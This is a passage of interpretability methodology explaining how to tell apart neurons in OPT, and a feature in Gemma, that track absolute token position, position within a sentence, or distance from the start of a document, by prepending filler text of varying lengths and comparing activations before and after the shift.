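If the researcher compares the two runs token by token over a text of 1,200 tokens, the absolute neuron changes state on two thirds of the tokens and the sentence neuron on none. If the researcher compares them by position instead, the absolute neuron's activations match exactly, and the sentence neuron's match only where sentences happen to line up.

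If the filler were 600 tokens long, a full period, the absolute neuron would look exactly like the sentence neuron, so the researcher should try several filler lengths. In OPT, the filler and text together must fit within 2,048 tokens.

The filler should also end with a full stop and a paragraph break. If it stops mid-sentence, the text's first sentence becomes a continuation of the filler, and the sentence neuron may not fire there. BOS should stay at the front, because moving it would change two things at once. Averaging over fillers on different subjects reduces the chance that a neuron responds to the filler's topic.

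The real Gemma feature is graded, so the researcher would project the residual stream onto the feature's direction for the same tokens before and after the shift, then correlate the two sets of values. The correlation should stay close to 1, except perhaps around the opening sentence, which is no longer at the start of the input.

To identify a neuron that tracks distance from the start of a document, a researcher can also run the test with and without an end-of-document marker between the filler and the text. If the neuron keeps its original activations on the text only when the marker is present, it probably tracks that distance.
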